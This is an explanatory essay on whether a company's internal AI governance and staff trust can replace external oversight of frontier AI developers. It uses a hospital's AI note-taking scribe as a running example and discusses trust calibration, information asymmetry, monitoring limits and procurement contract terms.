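# Can a company's own trust in AI replace outside oversight of frontier AI developers?

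## What the question compares

Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Hospitals, banks and public offices mostly use these models by buying products built on them. The vendor is the company that sells the product, either the developer itself or another software company.

Organisations that buy AI products have been building up internal governance, which includes their own tests, approvals, monitoring, human review and rules for staff. When this goes well, it produces internal trust, meaning that staff and managers grow confident in the tools they use. A separate effort aims to put AI developers under external oversight, meaning scrutiny by people the developer does not control, such as independent auditors, regulators and courts. The stated purpose of both efforts is AI that people can safely rely on, so an organisation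 that has spent heavily on its own controls may ask what scrutiny of the developer would add. The answer depends on which faults each kind of scrutiny can catch.

### A hospital and its note-taking tool

Suppose a hospital buys an ambient scribe, a tool that listens to a consultation and drafts the doctor's note. Health systems are adopting these tools fast. *Ambient AI Scribes as Emerging Infrastructure in the Learning Health System* (Togunwa and Platt, 2026) cites one large practice group that used them to generate more than 2.5 million notes in the first year.

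*AI Scribe in Specialized Rehabilitation* describes how one commercial product, Noteless, works. The clinician records the consultation. When it ends, the app sends the recording to a cloud service, where a speech-to-text model tuned to medical vocabulary transcribes it. A combination of large language models then condenses the transcript into a draft for the clinician, following the vendor's own prompts (standing instructions to the model) and some additional rules.

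In the running example, the software company pays to send transcripts to a frontier developer's language model. A hospital that writes the software itself still depends on a frontier developer. Singapore General Hospital developed its own scribe, Note Buddy, but the tool runs on OpenAI's GPT-4o, according to *Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe Among Clinicians and Patients*.

| Party | What it can see | What it can change |
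|---|---|---|
| Hospital (customer) | The consultation, the draft note, its own incident reports | Who uses the tool, how staff review drafts, the contract, whether to go on using it |
| Software company (vendor) | Its prompts, its own tests, whatever data the contract lets it keep | The speech-to-text step, the prompts and rules, which developer's model it calls |
| Frontier developer | How it trained and tested the model, how it guards it, versions it has not released | The model itself and the terms on which others may use it |

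NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* (2026) asks organisations such as hospitals to assign a clinical safety officer, keep a hazard log, train staff, and make sure that users approve every output before anyone acts on it. Hospitals should also collect and analyse their monitoring data independently of the manufacturer. Suppliers' duties include providing a clinical safety file and evidence that the product brings benefits in settings like those where the NHS would use it. But suppliers self-certify to join the national registry, and NHS England makes only preliminary checks that their submissions are complete, without endorsing them. If a faulty note harms a patient, the hospital may still be liable, though it can limit that exposure through its contracts.

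The hospital can learn only about the tool's outputs on its own. In one medical group's trial, clinicians audited a random selection of their own notes and found occasional omissions and hallucinations (details the model invented). The trial's report, *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, says independent validation is difficult because the development of the underlying models is proprietary, "so we must rely on output metrics". Togunwa and Platt write that vendors withhold the training data, the hallucination rate, and how well the tool performs for different groups of patients.

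Notes can also change when nobody at the hospital has changed anything. In *Feasibility of Tailoring Artificial Intelligence–Assisted Ambient Scribes for Intensive Care Unit Rounds*, researchers kept the prompt the same and replaced one language model with a later, larger one. Accuracy rose significantly, partly because the larger model wrote longer notes. Another swap might not help. When a vendor changes the model, the hospital will find out only if the vendor tells it or its own monitoring picks up the change.

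The developer knows little about the hospital. Fathom's *The Missing Layer*, which draws on interviews with business users of AI, grants that frontier developers mostly cannot see which workflows use their models or which decisions the models inform. This concession carries some weight because Fathom promotes independent verification of AI and has no obvious reason to excuse the developers. One of its interviewees, the property investor Dave Garland, complains that vendors present the reputation of the underlying model as validation of their own product, which he compares to calling a car safe because the engine is reliable. The reverse inference is just as shaky, since a scribe that writes accurate notes is at most weak evidence that the developer tested its model for dangerous uses or protects it from theft.

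### Trust and trustworthiness

Trust is something people give, while trustworthiness is a property of whoever or whatever receives it. Either can exist without the other. In a 2013 talk, *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, the philosopher Onora O'Neill called having more trust "a stupid aim". She would rather have more trust in the trustworthy and none in the untrustworthy, which requires judging whether a particular person or institution is competent, honest and reliable in the matter at hand.

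Four years earlier, in *What makes a Good Auditor?*, O'Neill had explained why surveys do not supply that judgement. Polls record attitudes, and people can hold attitudes that the evidence doesn't support. If 50,000 people buy a biscuit, they can all be wrong about it. Trustworthiness is much harder to measure, for a reason she thinks is fundamental. The untrustworthy have to hide their untrustworthiness, or nobody would deal with them.

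Surveys of AI at work have this limit. The World Economic Forum's *The future of work starts with trust* presents research by Workday, which sells workplace software, in which 62% of business leaders and 55% of employees were confident that their organisation would introduce AI responsibly. Those percentages could be the same whether or not the organisations deserved that confidence. They are even weaker evidence about the companies that trained the models, because the question did not ask about those companies.

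*An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, in the expectation that it will do something that matters, "irrespective of the ability to monitor or control that other party". In this model, how far one party trusts another depends on how readily it trusts anyone and on how it perceives the other's ability, benevolence and integrity. The model was developed for working relationships between people, but these factors apply well enough to companies. The hospital can form some view of the developer's ability from the notes, but it has far less evidence of the developer's integrity, such as whether the developer does in private what it has promised in public.

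Mayer and colleagues also distinguish trust from cooperation. People can cooperate with someone they do not trust if outside controls would punish deceit, because the controls remove most of the vulnerability. External oversight could therefore succeed by reducing the need to trust a frontier developer, even if nobody trusts the developer more.

The engineers Lee and See give the standard account of trust in machines in *Trust in automation* (2004). They class trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour, and they define "calibration" as the match between trust and what the automation can do. Too much trust leads to misuse. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not step in when the navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Too little trust leads to disuse, as when paper mill operators rejected automated controllers and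 lost the benefit of them. Trust should also change when capability changes, and it should be specific to the functions that deserve it. A doctor might be right to rely on an AI scribe for a routine consultation but wrong to rely on it for a patient with a strong regional accent, one of the cases where NHS England warns that performance may vary.

High trust in an AI tool is good only when it matches the tool's reliability. Doctors at two hospitals might be equally confident in their AI scribes and skim the drafts equally fast. That confidence mostly saves time if the scribe omits a medication from one note in ten thousand, but it is dangerous if the scribe does so in one note in fifty, and training that raised the doctors' confidence further would make matters worse. Using a scribe doesn't reliably correct misplaced confidence. *From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation* describes drafts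 that say a patient has a symptom the patient denied, or that attribute a family's medical history to the patient. Such notes can read as if a clinician wrote them, so doctors may check them less carefully and miss the mistakes.

Lee and See distinguish three kinds of information on which people base trust in automation: its performance (what it does), its process (how it works) and its purpose (why someone built it). People routinely infer one from another, so after a long run of good performance they assume the process is sound. Nearly all the hospital's direct evidence concerns performance. Its staff have watched the scribe write notes but haven't watched anyone train the model, so their confidence in the training rests on inference.

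### Quality that the buyer cannot judge

In economics, information asymmetry means that one side of a trade knows more than the other about what is being sold. George Akerlof's 1970 paper "The Market for 'Lemons'" gives the classic example of used cars. Buyers can't tell good cars from bad ones, so they won't pay extra for a good one, and owners of good cars stop offering them for sale.

Buyers can judge the quality of many goods after purchase, as they do when they drink a bottle of wine. Credence goods are harder to judge. *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2009) defines them as goods whose buyers may see some benefit but cannot tell whether they received the quality they needed, sometimes even afterwards. Car repairs are a standard example, because an owner whose car runs again may never learn whether it needed the new part. Medical treatment is another,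 and the paper adds complex software.

*AI Certification* (Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and colleagues, 2021) applies this to AI and distinguishes "credence attributes" from "Potemkin attributes". Credence attributes, such as bias, come to light only through repeated observation or at great expense. No single consultation shows that a scribe makes more errors with some patients than with others, though an organised review of several thousand notes could. Potemkin attributes, named after the façade villages of legend, are those that outsiders cannot establish without inside information. Examples are a system's security, how extensively its maker tested it, and whether the maker followed its own ethical principles in developing it. A large hospital with good auditors can learn something about its scribe's credence attributes, but more staff and more notes will not uncover the Potemkin ones.

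Buyers learn less from experience than one might hope, even when they can see the results. Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Life Gives You AI* with a small artificial market. Over ten rounds, participants could do a task themselves, such as spotting fake hotel reviews, or delegate it to one of ten AI systems, some of which were low-quality "lemons". People who had no information about the systems delegated too little when lemons were rare and too much when they were common, and they improved only slightly from round to round. Showing people each system's accuracy score, but not its data-quality score, helped them avoid lemons. The gain was large enough to offset a doubling in the number of lemons, though it was smaller when lemons dominated the market.

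Participants who saw both scores avoided the lemons but still underused the good systems. They handed over only about 58% of their decisions to systems that were right nine times in ten, and earned roughly 20% less than they could have. Choosing was also easier in the experiment than in a real purchase, because the researchers supplied the scores. A hospital gets its figures from the seller, and Erlei and colleagues point out that sellers have reason to publish what flatters them and leave out the rest.

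When buyers cannot judge quality, they need some other protection against dishonest sellers. Dulleck and colleagues compared possible protections in a laboratory market with 936 participants and 16 sets of rules. Sellers learned whether a customer needed a major or a minor treatment, but customers knew only the prices. Liability, which required sellers to provide a treatment good enough for the customer's need, helped most. Letting customers verify which treatment they had received made little difference, although in theory it should have worked just as well. Competition lowered prices and increased trade, but without liability it did not make the market more efficient. Reputation added almost nothing when there was already liability or verification.

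This result is limited evidence about AI because the rules of the laboratory game made inadequate treatment impossible, so liability worked perfectly. Outside the laboratory, somebody has to discover a fault and trace it to its source before anyone can be held liable, and information asymmetry makes both steps harder. Still, the result counts against the idea that a developer's wish to keep its reputation and customers will be enough.

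### What would count as a substitute

Internal governance and external oversight can both be worth having even if neither can replace the other. To replace external oversight, internal governance would have to detect the same faults that outside scrutiny of the developer would, get them corrected, and protect the same people.

Suppose the hospital's scribe now and then records a symptom that the patient denied. The hospital can detect this by checking drafts against recordings, but only if its governance covers bought-in tools, which it may not. In 2023, MIT Sloan Management Review's *Responsible AI at Risk* asked 18 experts whether companies' responsible-AI programmes dealt effectively with tools from outside suppliers. Only half agreed, and one who disagreed had found that the programmes concentrate on what the organisation builds itself. The hospital can correct the fault only in part.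 Its doctors can fix each note, but only the vendor can rewrite the prompt and only the developer can retrain the model. The hospital's checks protect its own patients, but they help patients at another hospital with the same scribe only if somebody passes the finding on.

A fault can also occur inside the developer. The developer might skip a safety test it had promised to run, leave the model open to theft, or give an unreleased version too much freedom on the developer's own computers. These faults may not show up in a medical note. If the hospital found out, it could stop buying, but that would not fix the fault, and the people at risk may include many who have never dealt with any of the developer's customers.

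Outside oversight can also miss faults. An auditor inside the developer can't know, for example, whether a tired doctor in a particular clinic reads the draft before signing it. The question therefore has to be asked separately for each kind of fault, and the main positions in the debate differ largely over which faults matter most and who can find or fix them.

Supporters of internal governance argue that the harms a customer must answer for appear where it uses the AI, and that its own staff are best placed to catch them. Supporters of procurement (choosing suppliers and setting contract terms) think customers can get the missing information and corrections by making them a condition of sale. Advocates of independent audits and binding law reply that some faults are beyond any customer's reach and some of the people at risk are nobody's customers, so outsiders with access and legal powers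 have to examine the developer. Others would not adopt binding rules, at least for now, because they doubt that regulators and auditors could pass the same three tests without imposing too great a burden.

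## The case for relying on a company's own AI governance

The case for internal governance begins with the claim that harm depends on use. A sentence invented by a language model does no damage until somebody acts on it. An editor can delete it from a draft advertisement in a minute, but in a medical record it may lead a doctor to order the wrong test. The customer chooses the setting, who reads the output and what they may do with it. Runquist (2026), in *Four Imperatives for US Health Systems Governing Racial Bias in Health Care*, writes for the leaders who buy, deploy and monitor AI tools, on the grounds that they "hold the most direct leverage" over whether those tools narrow or widen racial disparities.

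Customers also know best how they use a system. A hospital knows which of its clinics are noisy, which patients speak through an interpreter and which doctors see forty people a day. Laboratory results don't include these details. *Economic, ethical, and regulatory dimensions of artificial intelligence in healthcare* cites VinDr-CXR, a chest X-ray system whose performance declined notably when it moved from the laboratory to real use. An outside auditor who had seen only the laboratory results could easily have approved it.

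Customers have a reason to use this knowledge, because they take the blame when something goes wrong. According to Fathom, people harmed by an AI system sue the company whose name is on the product, not the model's developer. A hospital's own regulators can also already punish it for unsafe care, whatever the cause. This incentive weakens when nobody can trace the harm. If an AI scribe leaves an allergy out of a note and the patient reacts to a drug two years later in another city, the first hospital may never hear about it.

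The customer can also act faster than a regulator. A hospital that finds its AI scribe omitting medications from notes can turn the tool off that afternoon, while a regulator would have to learn of the problem, gather evidence and hear the company's side before it could order a change.

None of this requires the developer to be trustworthy. Hospitals get safe care from inexperienced doctors by limiting what they may do alone and checking their work, and a customer might get safe results from a flawed model the same way. If that works, the customer needs to know little about how the developer trained the model.

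### The steps of a good programme

Mount Sinai Health System in New York has put a lot of work into AI governance. Its descriptions of that work are partly promotional and give no error rates, so they are better evidence of how a large customer organises AI governance than of how well it works.

An organisation cannot govern AI tools it does not know about, so it needs an inventory. Mount Sinai's *Governance and Safety* describes a central list of all its clinical, operational and financial AI models. Staff propose new tools through an intake form, and an AI Review Board considers the requests. Patel's *How to Govern Externally Provided AI* advises companies to record which outside model each application uses and on what terms. If a hospital with such a record learned that a model had a fault, it could find every tool that depends on that model within minutes.

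The organisation then rates each tool by risk, because it cannot examine them all equally closely. *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics* recommends that a multidisciplinary committee define acceptable uses, classify clinical risk and assign each tool an accountable owner. An AI scribe whose drafts a doctor reads might be rated medium risk, and a tool that suggests drug doses might be rated high risk. Mount Sinai has separate committees for strategy, for risk and ethics, and for reviewing requests. A rural clinic could not staff them all, which is presumably why Runquist proposes a tiered approach for small hospitals and those that mainly serve poorer patients.

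The organisation then tests the tool on its own cases. Patel argues that these tests matter much more than published benchmarks, and suggests trying a product in a closed environment before signing a large contract. Mount Sinai's AI Assurance Lab uses simulated clinical workflows, and the health system runs small pilots with checkpoints before extending a tool to everyone. A hospital can also run a silent trial, in which the tool processes real cases but staff do not see or act on its output. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* finds support for silent trials as a step between tests on old records and live use, though researchers have not agreed on a standard way to run them.

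Testing is harder when someone else built the tool. Robbie Freeman, Mount Sinai's chief digital transformation officer, told Gamble in *Making the Experience Better* that before switching on a tool for clinical decisions, the health system needs to know how staff will use it and that it will not cause harm or increase disparities. For tools from outside, he said, strong relationships with vendors are critical. That is a concession from one of the better-resourced customers, since a good relationship depends on the vendor's willingness to share what it knows.

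Limits on data and permissions come before the tool goes live. Mount Sinai's guidelines forbid people who produce its communications to enter patient information into any AI platform the health system has not vetted and approved. *From principles to practice* (Ko, 2026) recommends that clinics using generative AI set boundaries on its tasks and restrict "write-back", the tool's ability to change the medical record. Unlike any kind of checking, these limits work even when nobody notices the error. For example, an AI scribe that cannot place orders cannot order the wrong drug, even if it mishears the consultation.

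Human review is the most commonly mentioned control. Ko pairs it with source traceability, which lets a reader trace a statement in the output to its source. With an AI scribe, a doctor might click on "no chest pain" and hear the patient say it. Without that link, the doctor has to rely on memory or replay the recording, and few doctors have time to replay it.

After launch, the organisation monitors the tool. *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics* recommends tracking technical performance, differences between patient groups, how often clinicians override the tool, near misses and unexpected effects on workflow, and validating the model again after any material update. Patel adds that vendors often put new AI features into products customers have already approved, so a new feature should trigger a new review if it changes the risk. Internal monitoring may also depend on an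 outside supplier, since Mount Sinai planned to evaluate a commercial platform from Signal 1 to centralise its monitoring, according to a press release carried by KBEW 98 Country.

Finally, the organisation needs a way to switch the tool off and must decide in advance what would trigger that. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI*, which synthesises earlier reviews, lists explicit criteria for restricting, suspending or retiring a tool among its recurring recommendations. A hospital might suspend its AI scribe if a monthly sample turned up two notes with a missing medication. To be able to do that in practice, it would also need doctors who can still write notes unaided and have enough time in their schedules to do so.

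These steps are sensible, but they rest more on expert agreement than on measured results. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI* presents its recommendations as propositions, not as a validated checklist. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* found only limited direct evidence of how organisations monitor, adapt and retire models in routine practice. Some cases are encouraging. *Economic, ethical, and regulatory dimensions of artificial intelligence in healthcare* reports that one large health system's governance framework enabled systematic monitoring and guided decisions about which tools to deploy and retire, but it is much less clear how well a typical hospital does.

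### Unknown errors and tired reviewers

Girish Nadkarni, Mount Sinai's chief AI officer, told Fathom that his programme's system combines human sign-off, measured error rates and "LLM-as-judge" evaluation, in which one language model grades another's output. He acknowledged that nobody can tell when the system makes its first mistake, or its only one.

Reviewers need a very large sample to rule out rare errors. Suppose they check 300 randomly chosen notes and find no serious error. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of drawing *n* clean notes in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. That chance is 5% when *p* is roughly 3/*n*, so 300 clean notes rule out, with 95% confidence, only error rates above about 1%. A hospital that produces 100,000 notes a year could still have nearly a thousand with serious errors. To rule out rates above one in 10,000, reviewers would need about 30,000 clean notes, and they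 could not miss any serious errors while reading them.

Nadkarni also pointed out that traditional assurance assumes a product always gives the same output for the same input. Language models don't, so a scribe that handled a recording correctly in testing might handle the same recording differently later. For AI agents, which take a series of actions on their own, he thinks health systems will need "a completely new set of continuous controls" that monitor outputs in real time.

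A model that grades other models can read every note an AI medical scribe writes, which no team of doctors could do. The Notre Dame-IBM Tech Ethics Lab's *Can we trust AI to judge* says the method promises speed and scale but raises questions about fairness and bias. A grading model built on the same underlying model as the scribe may also share its blind spots, and one that sees only the finished note cannot detect what the scribe left out.

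Someone still has to deal with the notes that the judge flags. If a hospital wrote 1,000 notes a day, two of which contained a serious error, and the judge caught both but also wrongly flagged 5% of the good notes, doctors would receive about 52 warnings a day, 50 of them false. After a few weeks, many would dismiss warnings without reading them, which clinicians call alert fatigue. If the hospital makes the judge less sensitive to spare its doctors, more errors will get through.

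Fathom says human review also suffers from automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion despite evidence against it. This bias gets worse as a tool improves, because a doctor who has approved 500 accurate drafts in a row has little reason to expect the next one to be wrong. Both problems grow with the number of AI-assisted decisions, so a control that works in a pilot with twenty volunteers may fail across seven hospitals.

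These problems weaken the claim that a customer can make any model safe by supervising it closely. Supervision misses some errors, and how many it misses depends partly on how often the model makes them. The problems do not by themselves favour external oversight of developers, because an auditor at the developer's office could not find the missing medication either.

Nadkarni does not consider internal governance sufficient. He told Fathom that auditing every use externally would be unworkable, but that for high-risk decisions an external audit "becomes almost a standard". He was talking about auditing a health system's use of AI, which is a smaller step than auditing the developer. Still, if an organisation with its own assurance lab wants outsiders to check its riskiest uses, organisations with far less capacity to check their own AI should probably want the same.

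### What staff surveys measure

*Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), the largest recent survey of trust in AI and reliance on it at work, suggests that careless checking is common. The University of Melbourne team surveyed 48,340 people online in 47 countries, including 32,352 employees, between November 2024 and mid-January 2025. The team ran the research independently, with funding from the university and KPMG, an accounting and consulting firm that sells AI governance services.

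The University of Melbourne's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge* reports that 58% of employees regularly used AI at work and about two in three had relied on its output without evaluating it. 56% had made mistakes in their work because of AI, and 57% hid their use of it or presented its output as their own. Only 40% said their workplace had a policy or guidance on generative AI.

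When Gillespie and colleagues compared complacent use across age and income groups, they counted people who did such things even "rarely". These shares measure how many employees have ever skipped a check, not how many do so routinely. The answers are also nearly two years old and self-reported, and people are more likely to understate such lapses than to exaggerate them.

An inventory will miss tools that employees hide, and many of those surveyed used free public tools instead of those their employer provided. Switching AI tools off may also be harder than it looks, since 43% said they had at least sometimes felt unable to complete their work without AI.

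Gillespie and colleagues modelled what predicts "critical engagement" with AI among employees whose organisations use it. Trust in AI at work was associated with less critical engagement (a coefficient of −0.24). Knowledge of AI had the strongest positive association (0.41), and responsible governance at work had a small positive one (0.11). These correlations can't show that trust causes people to check less, but they fit the idea that a governance programme can build confidence while weakening the human review it depends on.

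Training had mixed results in the same data. Among employees with AI training, 53% engaged critically most of the time or always, compared with 40% of those without it. But 63% of trained employees also used AI in complacent or inappropriate ways, compared with 46% of untrained employees, and they remained more likely to do so after the researchers accounted for how often they used it. Perhaps people who know the tools well feel entitled to cut corners. A hospital should not assume that a training course has fixed over-reliance.

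Low trust does not guarantee careful use either, since a doctor who is short of time may skip checks even if she is wary of AI. Workers in healthcare and social assistance, along with those in the arts, were among the least trusting of AI at work, at 46–48%, compared with 62–67% in finance and information technology. But after accounting for frequency of use, the researchers found no difference between industries in complacent or inappropriate use.

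Newer figures measure trust in employers more than trust in AI. McKinsey's *AI transformations run on trust* cites the 2026 Edelman Trust Barometer, in which 78% of employees trusted their employer "to do what is right". In McKinsey's own survey, trust in the organisation and its leaders was one of the strongest predictors of readiness to use AI. Employees with low trust in their organisation's support were 1.5 times as likely as those with high trust to feel anxious about AI-related changes at work. These findings are useful to a manager who wants staff to adopt a tool, but they have no bearing on whether staff should adopt it.

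Like the Workday figures on confidence in employers, these surveys cannot show whether a developer deserves trust. Employees can report from experience on their own use of AI and their employer's rules, but not on how a developer tests its models or protects them from theft. Trust also does not reliably rise as models improve. UNLEASH (2025) reports that public trust in AI fell from 63% to 56% between the 2022 and 2025 studies, although models became far more capable over that period.

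### Regulating uses instead of models

A related argument is that if harm depends on use, legislators should regulate uses rather than models. The same model may summarise a football match, assess a loan application and draft a medical note, so it has no single level of risk. Rules strict enough for the medical note would burden the football summary for no benefit. Many uses already have a regulator that understands them, and rules about outcomes do not need rewriting each time the technology changes.

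UK financial regulation works largely on this principle. BCLP's *AI Regulation in Financial Services* describes how regulators resisted calls for an AI-specific rulebook and kept their "technology-neutral, principles-based, and outcomes-focused" approach. They rely on general rules such as the Consumer Duty, which requires firms to deliver good outcomes for retail customers, and a regime that makes senior managers personally accountable. A bank that unfairly turns down borrowers breaks the rules whether or not it used AI.

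Firms like the approach but have struggled to apply it. The industry body TheCityUK, in its submission to a Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) review, asked for "targeted clarity" on how existing rules apply to specific uses of AI. The submission, *FCA review into the long-term impact of AI in retail financial services*, says this need is greatest where supply chains are complex and involve unregulated technology providers. Some TheCityUK members wanted non-binding worked examples, while others wanted clarification only where there was evidence of a clearly defined problem. On 19 October 2026, the FCA published examples of good and poor practice in consumer protection, governance and operational resilience. LawFuel's *FCA Issues Guidance for Firms on Their Use of AI* (2026), which carries an analysis by the law firm Latham & Watkins, says closer supervision of how firms use AI is likely to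 follow.

A comparison with drug testing partly supports this view. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a policy research centre, wants researchers to evaluate AI for the specific ways people use it. AI Now Institute's *Ex-Googlers Are Planning AI-Human Hybrid to Prevent Rogue Models* recounts her point that nobody judges a drug safe in general, since researchers test it for a particular illness, dose and type of patient. She was discussing evaluation, not law, but the same reasoning applies to law. However, drug regulators also inspect the factory, because a contaminated batch can hurt patients whatever illness they have.

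Language models can have faults of this common kind. Wharton's *The Complexities of Auditing Large Language Models* describes experiments in which models assessed job applicants. The researchers found modest disparities, often of a few percentage points. These persisted when the researchers changed the prompts, changed the setting from a diverse school district to a mostly White one, or removed the interview transcripts and left only résumés. The researchers conclude that the disparities probably come from how developers trained or aligned the models. They also stress that audits must match the use, because a model may behave differently in another task. An employer is well placed to measure the disparity in its own hiring, but it cannot retrain the model, and every other employer using the same model would have to find the disparity again.

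Financial regulators have run into the same difficulty. The FCA's Mills Review called the UK's existing framework a "credible foundation" but, as the law firm HSF Kramer reports, it also identified shared dependence on AI as a source of risks that fall outside the supervision of individual firms. If every bank's fraud checks rely on one model, those checks can all fail together even if each bank has followed its own rules. *FCA guidance warns about 'overreliance' on AI providers* (O'Hanlon, 2026) reports a similar concern in the October guidance.

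Regulating uses also assumes that customers can judge what they buy well enough to take responsibility for it. The FCA's work with around 140 financial firms during 2025 gives some reason to doubt this. According to MLex's *UK FCA flags challenges overseeing AI use by third-party suppliers in finance* (2026), the FCA found that firms face a "challenge" in assessing whether their suppliers' AI activities fit the firms' own risk frameworks. Holding a bank legally responsible gives it a strong reason to question its supplier closely, but no power to make the supplier answer. Rules on use also do little to address harms that begin at the developer before any customer uses the model.

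## The case for pressing vendors through procurement

A bank that cannot examine a vendor's model can still refuse to buy the product. Supporters of procurement pressure want customers to use that power more, by demanding information and legal rights before they sign. They argue that customers should ask while the vendor still wants the sale, because the customer will carry most of the liability and the vendor holds most of the information.

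### The accountability asymmetry

Fathom uses the term "accountability asymmetry" for a situation in which one company builds an AI system and another has to answer for its failures. The property investor Dave Garland told Fathom, "You can outsource a task to AI, but you cannot outsource the accountability." He complains that industries like his must absorb all the liability for "black box systems they neither control nor fully audit".

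Fathom, which promotes independent verification, quotes only a handful of people, so its account cannot show how often customers bear the consequences of a developer's mistake. But the UK law firm Trowers & Hamlins supports Fathom's view of the law, writing that an employer may be liable under the Equality Act 2010 if a recruitment tool it bought discriminates against candidates. The firm adds that courts and regulators are unlikely to accept the defence that the system came from a supplier.

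Companies are liable for many things they don't understand, such as lifts and boilers, and they insure themselves, so liability alone doesn't explain why a customer needs to see inside an AI product. Insurers can cover a lift because they can set a price from inspection reports and decades of claims. According to Fathom, they avoid AI systems that they cannot see into or price. A hospital that cannot insure against the risk has to reduce it, and the vendor has much of the information it needs to do that.

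techUK's *Lessons from the AI procurement frontline* (2026) makes the argument about timing most clearly. techUK, a trade association for technology companies, based the report on a half-day workshop of AI vendors, procurement staff, lawyers and risk managers in March 2026. The report calls procurement one of the most consequential control points in AI adoption. Maria Axente, who founded the consultancy Responsible Intelligence, argued at the workshop that organisations should treat procurement as part of governance instead of a commercial process running alongside it. Besides comparing prices and features, as a purely commercial buyer does, a buyer with a governance role could reject the cheapest AI scribe because its maker would not share any test results.

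Once the hospital has signed, it has less leverage over the vendor. Doctors get used to the tool, the records system comes to depend on it, and switching would mean retraining everyone. The hospital can negotiate again at renewal, but by then the vendor knows how difficult switching would be.

Vendors also add AI features to products that customers already have, as Patel noted. The techUK workshop found that they sometimes do so without the customer's knowledge, and that the contract often doesn't cover it. To keep its chance to ask questions, the hospital needs every software contract, even one that doesn't mention AI, to require its consent before the vendor turns on such a feature.

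### The industries that buy the most

A single hospital is a small customer, but businesses and governments together buy a lot of AI. More than half of businesses were paying for an AI product or service by September 2026, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis' *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026). The Open Contracting Partnership's *The surprising shifts in how the public sector is buying AI* (2025) reports that UK government contracts for AI projects had reached £573 million by August 2025, more than in the whole of 2024. US federal agencies committed $5.6 billion between 2022 and 2024.

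Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer of the US National Security Agency, builds on this in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Building Trust in AI Is Critical to the Frontier’s Future*. He wrote it in September 2026, two days after the heads of leading US developers publicly agreed that the industry needed to slow down, or "pace", its work so that safety and security controls could keep up. Nguyen argues that other companies share the job of pacing with developers and governments. He names finance, health care and life sciences as three of the largest purchasers of AI, and says that they, along with cybersecurity and technology firms, can "take the lead in pacing their own development and deployment".

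A bank that postpones a rollout until it has seen evidence delays the income that the developer hoped to earn from the model. Unlike pacing by developers, this does not stop anyone training a new model. *How bottom-line focused financial firms are finding ROI in AI* (Kell, 2026) describes financial firms as among the most aggressive adopters of AI in corporate America. Vendors would therefore notice if these firms held back, but the firms' eagerness to adopt AI also makes them less likely to do so.

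Nguyen reports that executives at the Council's meetings wanted "assurances of controllability", meaning that AI should be reliable, secure, confidential and safe. They needed these assurances to satisfy their own boards, regulators and clients. If many buyers ask for the same assurances, a vendor can prepare the evidence once for all of them, which lowers the cost of meeting each request. Even if buyers know what to ask for, they may not have enough power to change how developers behave.

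Nguyen also describes enterprises exploring open-weight models, mostly from China, which anyone can download, modify and run. This could undercut the strategy, because a customer that downloads such a model may have no contract with the company that trained it, and so nobody to press. In the same article, he asks Congress to authorise a self-regulatory organisation that could set and enforce standards for AI companies, so he is not offering purchasing power as a replacement for public oversight.

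### Public templates

Buyers can base their demands on public templates, the most detailed of which is the European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025). According to the European Commission's *Updated EU AI model contractual clauses*, a group of public buyers called the Community of Practice published the first set in September 2023, and the update has a full version for high-risk systems, a light version for other systems and a commentary. Inside Privacy's *EU's Community of Practice Publishes Updated AI Model Contractual Clauses* dates the update to 5 March 2025. The high-risk version carries a notice that it is a working document and not the Commission's official position. Using it is voluntary, but IAPP's *EU model contractual clauses for AI procurement* recommends it to private companies as a library of clauses.

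The procurement scholar Sanchez-Graells is less impressed. In *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement*, he found that the 2025 update mostly tightened cross-references to the EU's AI Act, and that the commentary gives buyers little help in using the clauses or fitting them into the rest of a contract.

Australia's Digital Transformation Agency, which sets digital policy for the federal government, issued model AI clauses in 2025. Australian Government Solicitor's *Legal update no. 327* explains that agencies can also use them when they buy ordinary software that includes AI. Later that year, the Digital Transformation Agency released a complete contract, the *AI Contract Template (Cloud version)*, with one set of terms for off-the-shelf AI and another for systems that the seller customises or builds. techpartner.news' *DTA exploring AI use in tender evaluations* reports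 that the agency will update the template as technology and policy change, and the law firm Maddocks notes that the government has promised further clauses in its AI Plan. The 2025 clauses are optional, but Dawson, Clarke and colleagues (2025), in *New model clauses for AI and what they mean for procurement*, expect other customers to copy at least some of them.

Capsticks' *Procurement in AI* (2025) describes a review by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, of 16 guidance documents for British buyers of AI. The institute concluded that together they gave local authorities no clear or comprehensive account of how to buy AI in the public interest.

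In April 2025, the US Office of Management and Budget told federal agencies in memorandum M-25-22 to avoid depending on a single vendor and to stop vendors from training commercial models on non-public government data without consent. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* describes a June 2026 presidential memorandum that directs national security agencies to adopt AI faster and revokes some Biden administration restrictions. An agency under orders to adopt AI quickly has less reason to hold out for better terms.

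### What each contract term does

**Documentation** addresses the simplest gap, that the customer doesn't know what is in the product. Under the EU clauses, the supplier must describe how it developed the system, where the training data came from, how accurate the system is for particular groups of people, and which risks it foresees. It must also disclose any pre-trained tools it took from other companies and their licensing terms. A hospital using these clauses would learn which developer's model its scribe uses and on what terms. AI Forum New Zealand's *Embed AI Governance in Procurement and Vendor Management* recommends asking for model cards or system cards, short documents about a model's purpose, tests and limits.

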